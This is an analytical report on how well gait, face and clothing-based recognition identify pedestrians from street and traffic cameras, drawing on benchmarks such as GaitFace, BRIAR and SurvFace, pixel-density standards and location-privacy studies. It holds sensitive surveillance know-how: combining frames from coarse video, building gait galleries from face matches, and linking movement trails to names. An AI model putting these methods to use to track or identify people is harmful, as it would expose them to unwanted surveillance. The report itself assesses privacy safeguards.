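SUSTech1K, a dataset of 1,050 people, records the same walkers under different conditions. A 2025 method recognised 87.9% of people when they walked normally and 84.5% when they carried a bag, but only 55.4% when they had changed clothes and 38.6% at night. A long coat hides the legs and changes the outline, and in the dark the software often can't extract a clean silhouette. Zhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026, with 53.6% recognised after a change of clothes and 28.3% at night.

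Training on the right examples can reduce the effect of clothes on recognition. The system in *Identity World Model* (Ye, Narayan and Patel, 2026) found the right person in 92.3% of searches after a complete change of clothes in CCPG, a dataset of 200 people who changed outfits. It uses colour pictures to predict what features the person would have in plain grey clothes, from the side, from behind and as a silhouette. It then gives more weight to the predictions that best suit the two recordings it is comparing.

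That network had trained on other people from CCPG. When the team trained it on a different dataset and tested it on CCPG, its accuracy fell to 39.4% for people who had changed all their clothes, but was 95.8% for people who had changed only their bag. An earlier colour method, BiggerGait, scored 23.2% and 86.7% in the same two tests. The people, cameras and network were the same in both tests, so the gap between a method's two scores is a fairly direct measure of how much it depends on people wearing the same clothes.

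Accuracy doesn't always fall so much in a new place. The same network identified 95% of people in SUSTech1K without having trained on it, and 80.5% of those who had changed clothes. But in the GaitFace study, gait models trained elsewhere picked the right person out of 70 in under a third of cases. A city installing gait recognition would not know in advance which of these results to expect. It could collect labelled video from its own cameras, but it would have to establish who people are, repeatedly and in different clothes.

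Recognition also depends on camera angle. Ye and colleagues' basic colour network scored 40.1% on people filmed from directly overhead, against 87.2% over the whole dataset, which mixes 33 viewpoints. Adding silhouette features lowered the overhead score by 21.9 points, presumably because a body seen from above is little more than a head and shoulders. Predicted side views helped by only 5.7 points. Cameras on street poles look down at shallower angles, so their results should fall in between.

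Most of these datasets show people walking steadily, but MEVID shows 158 people sitting, turning and walking past 33 cameras. On MEVID, the full system ranked the right person first in 64.6% of searches.

### How much of it is walking?

Researchers can test how much recognition depends on movement rather than body shape by removing the body's outline and keeping only the movement of the joints. Early methods that did this failed almost completely outside the laboratory. GaitGraph, a 2021 method that uses estimated joint positions, correctly identified 87.7% of people walking normally in the laboratory dataset CASIA-B, but only 1.3% of people in GREW, which was recorded outside the laboratory. In *DPAGait*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness of such methods largely to the loss of body shape. Errors in estimating joint positions from street video probably also contributed,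 so the result doesn't prove that movement is useless for recognising people.

Better estimates of the joints have improved recognition from body pose. *MHRGait* (2026) fits a jointed 3D model of the body to each frame and uses the model's pose to recognise people. It identified 68.2% of people in CCPG on average, well below the 88.6% that Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) achieved with silhouettes in *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition*. But its accuracy was only about four percentage points lower when people changed all their clothes than when they changed bags, while the silhouette method's was about nine points lower.

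Combining silhouettes with joint positions also helped in unfamiliar surroundings. A silhouette network trained on the CCPG dataset identified 38.4% of people in another dataset, SUSTech1K, and adding the joints raised this to 66.5%. So people's posture and movement carry a good deal of information about who they are, some of which the outline doesn't contain.

However, GaitSet, which ignores the order of frames, scored 36.7% on Gait3D, while GaitGL, a later network designed to use movement between frames, scored 29.7%. GaitBase, which also ignores frame order, reached 64.6% in 2023. A set of still silhouettes shows how far someone's arms and legs swing, so these networks can use part of the gait without its timing. Timing seems to have long been the least important part, at least for networks of that generation.

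*Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026), a study of players performing the same actions, found that a single frame supported recognition, and that using all the frames closed much of the remaining gap to video models. It also found that networks given full colour pictures tended to rely on static appearance, whereas silhouettes pushed them towards movement. Sports actions differ from walking, but *Language-Guided and Motion-Aware Gait Representation for Generalizable Recognition* (2026) also says that colour input makes it harder for a network to focus on gait.

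On this evidence, silhouette systems recognise people mainly by body shape and posture, and to a lesser extent by the timing of their movement. In colour systems, clothing can matter more than either if people don't change clothes. The name "gait recognition" is therefore somewhat misleading, and a rule that only stopped software from analysing movement would leave much of the identifying information available.

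New York's traffic cameras provide one image every second or two, which is too slow to show a walking cycle, since that takes roughly a second. But someone who spends 20 seconds in view would appear in ten or more images at scattered points in their stride, and a network that ignores the order of images could take those as input if the figures were large and sharp enough. The counting program of Dobler and colleagues sampled each camera far too rarely to capture gait in the strict sense, but that doesn't by itself rule out comparing body shape or clothes.

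### Combining face, gait and body shape

The most thorough tests of face, gait and body shape recognition together come from the Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR) programme, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme films people from up to 1,000 metres away and from drones at up to 400 metres, often through air turbulence that distorts the picture.

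*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, one of the systems built to recognise people by face, gait and body shape. It detects and tracks each person, repairs blurred face images where that seems likely to help, and computes a separate embedding for each of the three traits. Its gait component, BigGait, works from colour video. Its body-shape component was trained on synthetic 3D bodies and on pictures paired with phrases such as "long torso" and "short torso".

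The system then combines the scores, giving the face more weight when its image is of higher quality. In a simplified version, suppose a formula that relies on the face gives a candidate a score of 0.3, and one that relies on gait and body shape gives 0.8. If the estimated quality of the face image is 0.9, the combined score is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the quality is only 0.1, the combined score is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75. A candidate whose body matches well can therefore still score highly when the face is turned away.

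Liu and colleagues tested an ordinary closed search and an open-set search on difficult video of 424 people. In the closed search, they counted how often the right person was among the 20 best matches. In the open-set search, they set the threshold so that 1% of searches for people not in the gallery produced a false alert, then counted how many people in the gallery the system missed.

| What the system used | Right person in top 20, face usable | Right person in top 20, face unusable | Listed people missed, face usable | Listed people missed, face unusable |
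|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 80.0% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Gait | 93.2% | 90.6% | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Body shape | 82.9% | 79.1% | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| All three | 95.5% | 91.0% | 44.9% | 69.3% |

Gait does better than the face in the closed search, even when the face is usable, but in the open-set search it does much worse than a usable face. Each gallery held only about 880 people, so a top-20 list covers roughly 2% of them. Gait apparently narrows down the candidates well, but many strangers have a similar build and walk, so the right person doesn't stand out enough to clear a strict threshold.

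A false alert on 1% of searches is also far too many for a street as busy as Croydon's, and a stricter threshold would make the system miss a larger share of people than the table shows. When the face is unusable, the full system already misses nearly seven in ten people. Gait and body shape would therefore be a poor basis for stopping passers-by. They could be much more useful to an investigator with recorded video and time to look through 20 candidates.

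The BRIAR error rates may be higher than street cameras would produce, because much of the video is harder to analyse than anything a camera at a junction would record. On the other hand, the gallery was unusually rich, with an average of about 90 still pictures and 11 video sequences per person, whereas a police watchlist may hold only one photograph of each person.

In a test of whether two recordings show the same person, the gait part of the system recognised 66.3% of true pairs at a false match rate of 0.1%, up from 18.9% in the team's previous version. The team credits the switch to BigGait. Repairing blurred face images helped less, cutting the share of missed people from 52.4% to 49.9% in a separate test.

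NIST has also tested the system on BRIAR video, using a gallery with one frontal photograph of each person. FarSight missed 32% of listed people at the 1% setting, while two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. The test covered face recognition in video, so it supports the face part of the system, but the gait figures still come from the developers' own measurements.

### Gait recognition in use

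The best-known seller of gait recognition is Watrix, a company in Beijing. In 2018 its chief executive, Huang Yongzhen, told the Associated Press (AP) that its software was 94% accurate and could identify people up to 50 metres away, even with their backs turned or their faces covered. The AP reported that police in Beijing and Shanghai were already using it. At the time, the software couldn't analyse live video and took about ten minutes to search an hour of footage.

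The 94% is a vendor's claim, and it means little without the size of the gallery and the false match rate. It is close to the 95% that GaitSet reached a year later in a laboratory test of 50 people walking normally. The same network identified fewer than half of the people in GREW. Huang Yongzhen is also one of the academics behind the 2026 silhouette method of Huang and colleagues, which reached 80.8% on GREW, 64.8% after a change of clothes in SUSTech1K and 29.6% at night in the same dataset. These benchmark results are for a research method and don't show how well the company's product works for the police.

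Courts have dealt with an older kind of gait evidence, in which an expert such as a podiatrist compares how a person on CCTV walks with how a suspect walks. The Royal Society's *Forensic gait analysis: a primer for courts* (2017) found no evidence that gait is unique at the level of detail these experts can measure. It also found no credible database of how common particular features of a walk are. Without one, an expert can say that two people both turn out their left foot, but not how many other people do.

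Automated systems avoid part of this problem because developers can measure their error rates. To identify someone by name, though, they need a gallery that links names to gait or body shape, and police and passport offices mostly hold photographs of faces. An operator could build such a gallery by using face recognition at one camera and storing each person's gait and body embeddings under the name it returns. The operator could then search for those people at cameras that film them only from behind.

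## Does low resolution prevent identification?

Face and gait recognition both need detailed images, so a city might protect pedestrians by using cameras whose resolution is too low for either. *Patterns of Urban Foot Traffic Dynamics* makes this argument for New York's traffic cameras. Software can often detect a person in an image that is too coarse to show who the person is, so a city may be able to count pedestrians without recording images that could identify them.

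The New York detector relied on the gap between the resolution needed to detect people and the resolution needed to identify them. Dobler and colleagues set it to evaluate regions as small as 2 by 2 pixels, smaller than usual. But they tested only detection, so the study doesn't show whether people could be identified in the same images.

### How coarse can an image be and still show people?

Callemein, Van Beeck and Goedemé (2020), in *How low can you go?*, looked for the lowest resolution at which a detector still works, because they wanted to count people in meeting rooms without revealing who was there. They filmed five rooms and shared desk areas with a 360-degree ceiling camera at 876 by 876 pixels, then shrank the images to 448, 160 and 96 pixels on each side. They used two existing detectors to mark the people in the full-size images, then used these marks to train a new detector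 for each smaller size. In 100 images also marked by hand, the existing detectors found 299 people, missed 36 and marked 13 who weren't there.

In rooms from its training data, the detector gave acceptable results at all three image sizes, including the smallest, which has 9,216 pixels, about a ninth as many as a New York frame. In an unfamiliar room, only the 448-pixel version worked adequately, and training on pictures from more places didn't reliably help. So detection also suffers when images get coarser, and a city can't assume that a detector that works at one corner will work at the next.

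The 96-pixel limit came from the network, which halves the image's width and height five times and needs at least 3 pixels on each side at the end (3 × 2⁵ = 96). A different design might work with smaller images.

Callemein and colleagues conclude that the small pictures protect privacy because the people in them are "not recognisable by human beings". They didn't test recognition software, which may use differences that people can't see. They also cite a user study in which people felt that a mild blur better protected their privacy, but this doesn't show whether software could still identify them.

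The proposed remedy for unfamiliar rooms is to have a newly installed sensor record high-resolution footage for the first few hours and train a detector on it. A street camera set up this way would film passers-by in high resolution before switching to low resolution. New York's planners may also want sharper pictures, since a detector that misses 57% of pedestrians is a good reason to buy better cameras.

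### Pixels per metre

The detail an image holds about each person depends on the width of the scene as well as the number of pixels. An image 352 pixels wide can show a face fairly well if the camera is aimed at a doorway, but the same camera aimed at a large square shows people only as specks. Engineers therefore use pixel density, the width of the image in pixels divided by the width of the scene in metres at the distance where people stand.

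The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, lists pixel densities for different tasks in *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025). In October 2025, this edition replaced one from 2014 and redefined the levels. The 2014 edition had six levels, from 12.5 to 1,000 pixels per metre, with 250 as the level for identifying a person "beyond reasonable doubt".

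That figure dated from analogue television, according to *New release of IEC 62676-4* (Euro Security, 2025) by Michael Meissner, who led the revision. It was based on the assumption that a viewer could clearly identify someone whose body filled the height of the screen. Forensic experts objected that no picture can remove reasonable doubt, and the new list has no level called "identify".

The names and uses in the following table come from *New Standard for Video Surveillance*, an article by JVSG, which sells camera-planning software. The last three columns show the widest scene that an image of each width can cover at that density.

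| Level | Pixels per metre | Typical use | Scene at 352 pixels | Scene at 1,920 pixels | Scene at 3,840 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | Noticing distant movement | 17.6 m | 96 m | 192 m |
| Outline | 40 | Seeing which way something moves | 8.8 m | 48 m | 96 m |
| Discern | 80 | Following people, vehicles or animals | 4.4 m | 24 m | 48 m |
| Perceive | 125 | Following people's movements more closely | 2.8 m | 15.4 m | 30.7 m |
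| Characterise | 250 | Describing a person's type, gait and behaviour | 1.4 m | 7.7 m | 15.4 m |
| Validate | 500 | Confirming a known person | 0.7 m | 3.8 m | 7.7 m |
| Scrutinise | 1,500 | Identifying a person with high certainty | 0.2 m | 1.3 m | 2.6 m |

Meissner writes that 500 pixels per metre is enough for most face recognition software, and that the 1,500 level matches the quality of a passport photo. The standard helps buyers get enough detail for a task, so recognition may still work below the level it recommends. If a city had promised to stay below the standard's level for recognising people, its limit would have doubled from 250 to 500 pixels per metre in October 2025, although the software was the same as the month before.

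### A street 20 metres wide

Suppose a camera's view is 20 metres wide where people walk, roughly the width of a city street with its pavements, and a person 1.7 metres tall is in view. An adult's face is about 16 centimetres wide, and the centres of the eyes are about 6.3 centimetres apart.

| Image width | Pixels per metre | Width of face | Distance between eyes | Height of body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
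| 352 pixels | 17.6 | 3 pixels | 1 pixel | 30 pixels |
| 1,920 pixels (full HD) | 96 | 15 pixels | 6 pixels | 163 pixels |
| 3,840 pixels (4K) | 192 | 31 pixels | 12 pixels | 326 pixels |

The distance between the eyes, called the inter-pupillary distance, is a more reliable measure of facial detail than the size of a box around the face, because the box may include varying amounts of hair and background.

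At 352 pixels, both eyes fit into one or two pixels and the density is below the lowest level in the standard, so the New York claim about faces is sound for this view. Turkcan and colleagues found that most of the network's cameras still delivered images of this size in 2026, but the claim would need to be checked separately for the other 140 cameras. These figures describe the images the city publishes, and an operator can record sharper pictures than it publishes.

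Pixel density rises as people get closer to the camera, even though the number of pixels in the image stays the same. Someone at half the distance covers twice as many pixels in each direction. If the view is 20 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres, a face 10 metres away has about 2 pixels between the eyes and one 5 metres away has more than 4. A camera on an eight-metre pole can't be within 5 metres of the face of anyone on the pavement, but one above a shop door can.

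The other is zoom, which operators can use on many of New York's cameras. If an operator narrows the view from 20 metres to 5, the distance between the eyes rises from 1 pixel to more than 4, and with a 2-metre view it reaches 11. The public feed would show these sharper faces until the operator zoomed out.

### What software can do with 4 pixels between the eyes

*GaitFace* (Komaty, Luevano and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition at about this level of detail. The team works at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, and its funders included Frontex, the EU's border agency. The researchers recruited 70 people and simulated a border crossing where travellers register by phone and cameras recognise them from far away.

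Each volunteer filmed their own face indoors for 15 seconds with a phone. Outdoors, they walked a set path up to 100 metres from the cameras, in two sessions several weeks apart. They walked normally, with a bag, in a different jacket and while pretending to make a call. One camera stood at ground level and others on the third floor, 9 to 10 metres up. The team used four published face recognition networks to compare faces from these videos with the phone recordings.

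At 100 metres, a long-range zoom lens captured faces at about 210 by 250 pixels, with 55 pixels between the eyes. The networks missed 0.9% to 1.8% of true matches when they had one phone picture of each person, and 0.4% to 1.3% when they had 20, so the distance gave almost no protection against identification.

Without zoom, the average face was 18 by 22 pixels, with 4 pixels between the eyes. That is about 63 pixels per metre, an eighth of the density that Meissner considers enough for most face recognition software. From ground level, the networks did better the more frames they combined. The best two recognised about 80% of true pairs when they combined 40 frames and compared them with ten phone pictures of the face at different angles.

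Komaty and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of comparisons between different people would match, but they measured that rate on a different, generally sharper set of photographs. The false match rate on coarse faces may have been higher, because blur removes some of what distinguishes people. The 80% also comes from one-to-one comparisons, so it doesn't measure how often a search of a large gallery would find the right person.

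One of the smallest networks, EdgeFace, beat the largest. Komaty and colleagues suggest that the larger network relies on fine detail that low-resolution images lack. If so, a test using the network that works best on good photographs may understate how well people can be identified from traffic camera images.

From the third floor, the same four networks did little better than guessing. Their equal error rates (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common) were 36.7% to 43.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

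The paper attributes the difference to the loss of resolution, but it reports a single average face size for the ground and third-floor images, so pixel count doesn't obviously explain it. Camera height probably doesn't either, because a camera 10 metres up views someone 100 metres away at a downward angle of only about six degrees. The cameras and lenses may have mattered, or the third-floor faces may have been smaller than the average. Two cameras at the same site gave very different results, so a city would have to test its own cameras to know which result it would get.

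In another test, volunteers walked towards the ground-level camera from 100 metres away to 3 metres, and the distance between their eyes in the image grew from 4 to 115 pixels. Recognition from single frames failed at the far end of the path and was nearly perfect at the near end. People had to come closer to be recognised when the threshold was stricter. A camera that can't recognise anyone at the far end of a street may therefore recognise people who walk up to it, and tracking could then link their identity to the rest of their path.

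The 70 volunteers were mostly light-skinned, and all knew that cameras were filming them. The cameras were good consumer models, whereas a public traffic feed adds compression. The 80% figure for 4 pixels between the eyes is therefore optimistic, and the New York example has only 1 pixel between the eyes.

### Benchmarks on coarse faces

Tests on larger collections give similar results. Dilaver and Riggan (2026), in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints*, adapted a face recognition network to poor images. They left most of the network unchanged and trained small added modules on low-resolution faces. At test time, a separate program rated each image's quality and reduced the modules' influence on good images.

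On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of good photographs, the network correctly judged whether two pictures showed the same person 99.8% of the time. On TinyFace, a collection of very small faces, it ranked the right person first in about 76% of searches. On SurvFace, a collection of faces from surveillance cameras, similar networks did so in only about 20% of searches.

When Dilaver and Riggan included strangers in the SurvFace test and allowed a false alert for 10% of them, their best method found about 7% of the people it should have found, and an earlier approach found 4%. Allowing false alerts for 30% of strangers raised the best result only to 14.7%. On a street as busy as Croydon's, a 10% rate would mean 47,000 false alerts during the pilot while finding one listed person in 14, which would make the method worthless as a live watchlist system.

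The gallery pictures in both collections are also coarse. That suits a search that compares images from two poor cameras, but police usually have a sharp custody photograph of the person they are looking for. GaitFace compared coarse video with good phone pictures, which is closer to a police search. SurvFace therefore probably understates how well police could identify people in similar video, although its pictures differ from GaitFace's in other ways too.

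### Why 40 frames help more than one enlarged frame

An investigator who has only blurred footage of a face can combine several frames or use software to sharpen one. Combining frames uses information the camera recorded, while sharpening a single frame largely fills in missing detail based on the faces the software was trained on.

Several frames of a moving person can show detail that a single low-resolution frame loses. For example, four narrow strips of a face might have brightness 20, 80, 80 and 20. A camera whose pixels each cover two strips records their averages, 50 and 50, so the bright patch in the middle disappears. If the person has moved by half a pixel in the next frame, one pixel covers the two middle strips and records 80, so the bright patch shows up.

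Combining frames also reduces random noise, such as the grain in a picture taken at dusk. If the noise in each frame is independent, averaging n frames reduces it by a factor of √n, or about 6.3 for 40 frames. GaitFace can benefit without rebuilding a sharp picture, because combining the evidence from many frames also cancels some of the errors in individual frames.

The gain from combining frames is limited. The frames must show the same person, the software has to allow for movement between them, and the person's expression or head position may change. Forty frames also share the same lens, lighting and compression, so some errors remain however many frames the software adds. This may be why GaitFace's best result was only around 80%.

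Single-image super-resolution software turns one coarse picture into a detailed one. In the example, it would start from 50 and 50, but the original strips could have been 20, 80, 80 and 20, or 50 four times, or 80, 20, 20 and 80. Nothing in the coarse picture shows which is right. A network trained on faces fills in a combination that is common in faces.

Enlarging an 18-by-22-pixel face to the 112 by 112 pixels that recognition networks often use requires software to produce 12,544 pixel values from 396 measured ones. Dilaver and Riggan point out that many different sharp faces can correspond to the same coarse one, which makes it hard for software that enlarges faces to preserve identity. Recognition networks may also do worse on generated faces because these differ from real photographs.

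Super-resolution can still help a little when the coarse picture contains useful detail that a network handles badly. Liu and colleagues found that repairing blurred faces slightly reduced the share of people missed. But an enlarged face looks convincing whether or not the added detail is right, and a police officer or reporter may trust it more than the blurred original. Part of the danger for pedestrians is that the software could produce a clear picture of somebody else.

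Anyone who saves New York's public feed could collect about 40 frames of a person who waits a minute or so for a bus, but the person's face would usually have far fewer pixels than the faces in GaitFace.

### Gait in coarse and slow video

Gait recognition needs fewer pixels per metre than face recognition. Networks usually take silhouettes 64 pixels high, and a 1.7-metre person is that tall at about 38 pixels per metre. When the view is 20 metres wide, a full-HD image has 96 pixels per metre and a 352-pixel-wide image has about 18. The New York pedestrian is 30 pixels tall, with arms one or two pixels wide, and each pixel covers about 6 centimetres. Enlarging the silhouette to 64 pixels doesn't add detail. The silhouette could still distinguish a very tall person from a short one, but probably not two people of similar build.

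GaitFace tested gait at a higher density. If the walkers appeared at the same 63 pixels per metre as the faces, they were about 108 pixels tall, which is enough for the networks. Each search compared a walk from the second session, in a different direction, with a gallery of one normal walk per person from the first session. From the third floor, the best network, GaitBase, chose the right person out of 70 in 26.8% of searches for normal walks and 24.0% after a change of jacket. At ground level, where the camera had been moved between sessions, DeepGaitV2 had the best result, 28.7%.

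A random guess would be right 1.4% of the time, so the best networks did about 20 times better than chance. That is not accurate enough to identify someone on its own, but it could shorten a list of suspects. The third-floor result matters most here because face recognition from the same height was close to guessing, so a camera that can't be used to recognize faces may still collect useful information about bodies.

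BiggerGait, which uses colour images, scored only 8.8% from the third floor and 3.2% at ground level. Komaty and colleagues attribute these low scores to the difference between its training videos and their own.

Sayera, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *RobustGait*, studied poor images more directly. They degraded colour videos in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity, then extracted silhouettes and ran six gait networks on them. Earlier tests often altered the finished silhouettes, which skips the extraction step, where blur does much of its harm.

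In tests by Sayera and colleagues, blur, compression, image noise and objects blocking the view reduced gait recognition most. Fog, rain and snow did less damage because the outline of the body usually survived. The most resilient network, SwinGait, recognised 90.9% of people walking normally in the original laboratory videos and 66.4% in the damaged ones. Training that included damaged videos raised its accuracy on them to 76.3% but lowered its accuracy on the originals to 85.9%. The tests didn't include pedestrians only 30 pixels tall, but blur and compression are common in traffic feeds.

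SwinGait also did badly on the surveillance video in MEVID. When trained only on laboratory videos, it ranked the right person first in 6.3% of searches, and training on damaged video raised this to 9.2%. Ye and colleagues' colour system did about seven times better on the same collection, so the low score reflects the network and its training at least as much as the footage.

A low frame rate is a weaker protection than it seems, because only some gait recognition networks need consecutive frames. *Watch Where You Move* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents one that merges every three neighbouring frames in its first stage. At 30 frames a second, those frames span less than a tenth of a second. At one frame a second, they span two seconds, or about two full walking cycles, and are too far apart to capture the movement between them. Sayera and colleagues found that GaitSet, which ignores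 the order of frames, stayed stable when frames were missing or frozen, while networks that depend on frame order lost much of their accuracy.

One image a second can even cover the whole walking cycle. If someone's cycle takes exactly one second, every image shows the same pose. If it takes 1.1 seconds, each image shows a pose about a tenth of a cycle away from the last, so 11 images cover the full range. In New York, the small size of the figures therefore probably protects people from gait recognition more than the slow feed does.

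### The conditions that make low resolution a safeguard

A city that relies on coarse images should limit pixel density as well as image size. The limit has to hold at the closest point where a camera can see a face and at the longest zoom an operator can use. One pixel between the eyes corresponds to about 16 pixels per metre. The GaitFace result shows that a city can't promise that nobody can be recognised at 63 pixels per metre, at least if someone can collect 40 frames. The studies here don't establish a safe value between 16 and 63, so a city choosing 30 or 40 would have to test it with several networks, including small ones.

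Identification also depends on the number of images of each person. A limit of one image every 80 seconds would prevent most combining of frames, but it protects people only if it also applies to the public feed and to anything the operator stores.

Low resolution protects people better from strangers with huge databases than from someone who already knows who is likely to be there. Suppose a system finds 80% of true matches, like the best GaitFace networks, and actually has a false match rate of 1%. In a gallery of 10,000 people, each passer-by would match about 100 wrong records, so the search would reveal very little about who they were. If a landlord searched pictures of 20 tenants instead, the right tenant would match 80% of the time, and there would be only a 17% chance that any of the other 19 matched as well. The landlord might also know that only tenants use the door.

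Finally, any protection from low resolution lasts only while the cameras stay coarse. If New York replaced a 352-pixel camera with a full-HD one, the distance between a person's eyes in the 20-metre view would rise from 1 pixel to 6, more than in GaitFace's coarse images. The pole, the view and the counting software could stay the same, and residents would probably not notice. A privacy assessment that relied on the old resolution would then be wrong, so the city should have to repeat it whenever it changes a camera, a lens or the published feed.

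Recognition software can also improve while the cameras stay the same. Networks that Dilaver and Riggan trained from scratch on CASIA-WebFace, an older and smaller collection of faces, scored 55% to 60% on TinyFace. A network of the same design trained on the larger WebFace4M collection scored 74.8% before any adaptation to coarse images. A stored image that is too coarse to identify someone today may therefore become identifiable later. Better software would find little more in a face with a single pixel between the eyes, but a face with 5 or 6 pixels between the eyes may contain enough detail.

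## Can someone be identified without a face or gait match?

When a face is hidden and the figure is too small for gait recognition, a camera still records roughly what a person is wearing and where they are going. An operator can use clothes, build and bags to link pictures of the same unnamed person from several cameras. This produces a trail of places and times that can lead to a name even if no picture shows a face.

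### Matching people by clothes and build

Re-identification software compares pictures of whole bodies, and developers train it much as they train gait networks. According to *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025), the training collections consist mainly of small pictures of one person each, which a human or a detector has cropped from a larger scene. Each picture has labels for the person and the camera. In tests on Market1501, a standard collection, the software gets a picture from one camera and has to find the same person in pictures from other cameras.

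The network learns whatever best separates the people in its training data. If each person wears the same outfit throughout that data, it can rely on features such as coat colour, which work well until people change clothes. A system in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) ranked the right person first in 96.5% of searches on Market1501 and 86.8% on MSMT17, a harder collection. As in the gait tests, the gallery always included the right person.

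Researchers also report mean average precision, which measures how near the top of the ranking all the correct pictures come. If the gallery holds two pictures of the person and the software ranks them first and fourth, its precision is 1/1 at the first correct picture and 2/4 at the second, so the search scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. These scores are then averaged over all searches. The *Thinking Before Matching* system scored 92.5% on Market1501 but only 46.2% on PRCC, a collection of 221 people who each appear in two outfits.

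Other tests show the same weakness. In the usual PRCC test, the software gets a picture from one camera and must find the same person at another camera in different clothes, according to *MINER* (2026). *QA-ReID* (2026) reports that an ordinary image network ranked the right person first in 55.0% of PRCC searches and 34.0% of searches on LTCC, which has 152 people with an average of about three outfits each (*Try Harder*, 2025). Also giving the network a map of the person's body parts raised these figures only to 58.2% and 37.5%.

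Developers have tried to make the software ignore clothes. *Try Harder* describes using image generators to change the outfits of people in training pictures, so that the software learns not to rely on clothing. Other groups fit a 3D body model to each picture and compare the shapes. But *SAS-VPReID* (2026) reports that such methods often need sharp pictures from similar angles, and may fail when blur and low resolution hide the shape of the body. With a low-resolution street camera, the software therefore relies on the colour of people's clothes, and can recognise someone only until they change.

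Software also does worse in places where it hasn't trained. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) compared 11 models on nine datasets. Models trained on labelled pictures of people did best on their own kind of data and "crumble" on other data. Models trained to connect pictures with text held up surprisingly well, although they hadn't been trained for re-identification. A general model that works in an unfamiliar street would spare an operator the labelling, which is a real obstacle. DeepChange, a dataset from 17 outdoor surveillance cameras, has 178,407 pictures of 1,121 people, according to *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026).

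General models may also help check the results. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026) uses a vision-language model to reorder the top candidates from an ordinary search, with instructions to focus on build, skin tone, gender and apparent age because these stay the same when someone changes clothes. Reducing the search's reliance on clothing can therefore increase its reliance on race, sex and age.

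### Searching video by description

An investigator who has only a witness's description of someone can still search for that person in recorded video. Track, a product of the American video analytics company Veritone, lets users search by body size, gender, hair, clothes, shoes and accessories, and builds a timeline of one person's appearances across different cameras. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025) reported that Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and that federal prosecutors had begun using it in August 2024. Customers can add footage from body cameras, drones, YouTube and residents' doorbell cameras.

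Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, described Track as a way to help find suspects "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". StateScoop (2024) reported that the company's website advertised it as working "without using biometric data". American face recognition rules often refer to biometric data, so a search by coat and rucksack may fall outside them. The Marshall Project (2025), a criminal justice newsroom, called such tools a way for police departments to skirt the rules. However, MIT Technology Review could not establish whether police were using Track in places that ban face recognition.

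Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, replied that Track is a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of a video faster, not a general surveillance system. The software can fit both descriptions. It can save an officer from watching ten hours of empty footage, but its timeline of one person's movements is a surveillance record whatever the purpose. In 2025 the product worked only on recorded video, though Steelberg claimed it would handle live feeds in less than a year.

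Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, pointed out that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has the same profile every day. If one passer-by in five wears a black coat, one in ten carries a red backpack and one in twenty wears yellow boots, then about one in 1,000 has all three, assuming that the choices are unrelated. Among 10,000 people a day, that leaves about ten, few enough for an officer to look through their pictures in a minute. But a description such as "man, dark jacket, jeans" would fit hundreds of people. Neither Veritone's executives nor its critics gave error rates.

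The Marshall Project wrote that the algorithm couldn't be used to track people by skin colour. A company spokesperson made a narrower claim to MIT Technology Review, saying that users can't search by skin colour but that the algorithm does use skin tone to tell people apart.

### How a trail leads to a name

If software has linked a series of sightings under a serial number, the first and last of the day are the most useful for identifying the person, because most people start and end the day at home. If the trail repeatedly begins at the door of a house, an address register or a look at the doorbell narrows it to a household. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey, describes an early test in which the researcher John Krumm took two months of movement records, estimated where each person lived, and looked the addresses up in a telephone directory. In some cases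 the directory gave the right person's name.

Knowing someone's workplace as well as their home makes them easier to identify, since few people share both. How much easier depends on how precisely the records locate each place. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a study in which up to 35% of phone users could be identified from their two most-used phone masts by someone who knew their home and work addresses. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* cites another study, based on US census data, in which home and workplace identified only about 5% of people. A street camera aimed at a front door would locate the home far more precisely than a phone mast.

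A dated photograph can identify someone as effectively as an address. New York once released taxi trip records with the cabs' identities disguised so poorly that outsiders could recover them. Paparazzi pictures often show a cab's number, and *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* explains that people could combine the pictures with the records to follow celebrities' trips. A card payment can also identify someone. If a shop's records show that a named customer paid at 13:07, and only one trail enters the shop at 13:05 and leaves at 13:09, the whole trail belongs to that customer.

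Hiding the real locations in movement data offers limited protection. *Breaking Anonymity at Scale* (2025) examines a published dataset of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan. An earlier team had worked out which part of the country the data came from by matching the pattern of places.

### Four places and times

*Unique in the Crowd*, published in 2013 by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, examined the phone records of about 1.5 million people. It found that four randomly chosen points from a person's trail, each a place and time, were enough to single out about 95% of the people. For example, if only two people were at the station at 8 a.m. and in the same office block at 9 a.m., and only one of them was at a certain gym at 6 p.m., the three points together match only one person.

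The study later served as evidence in a lawsuit over police surveillance planes. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the judges of the Fourth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, noted how rough the study's data were. The records covered 15 months and gave each phone's hourly position to within 0.15 kilometres in cities and up to 15 kilometres in the countryside.

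The 95% is the share of trails that four known points would be enough to single out. Putting a name to a trail also requires knowing whose points they are, for example from the person's social media posts or from having seen them in the street. A colleague or a former partner could easily know four. A stranger with no other information could not name the person, even if the trail were unique.

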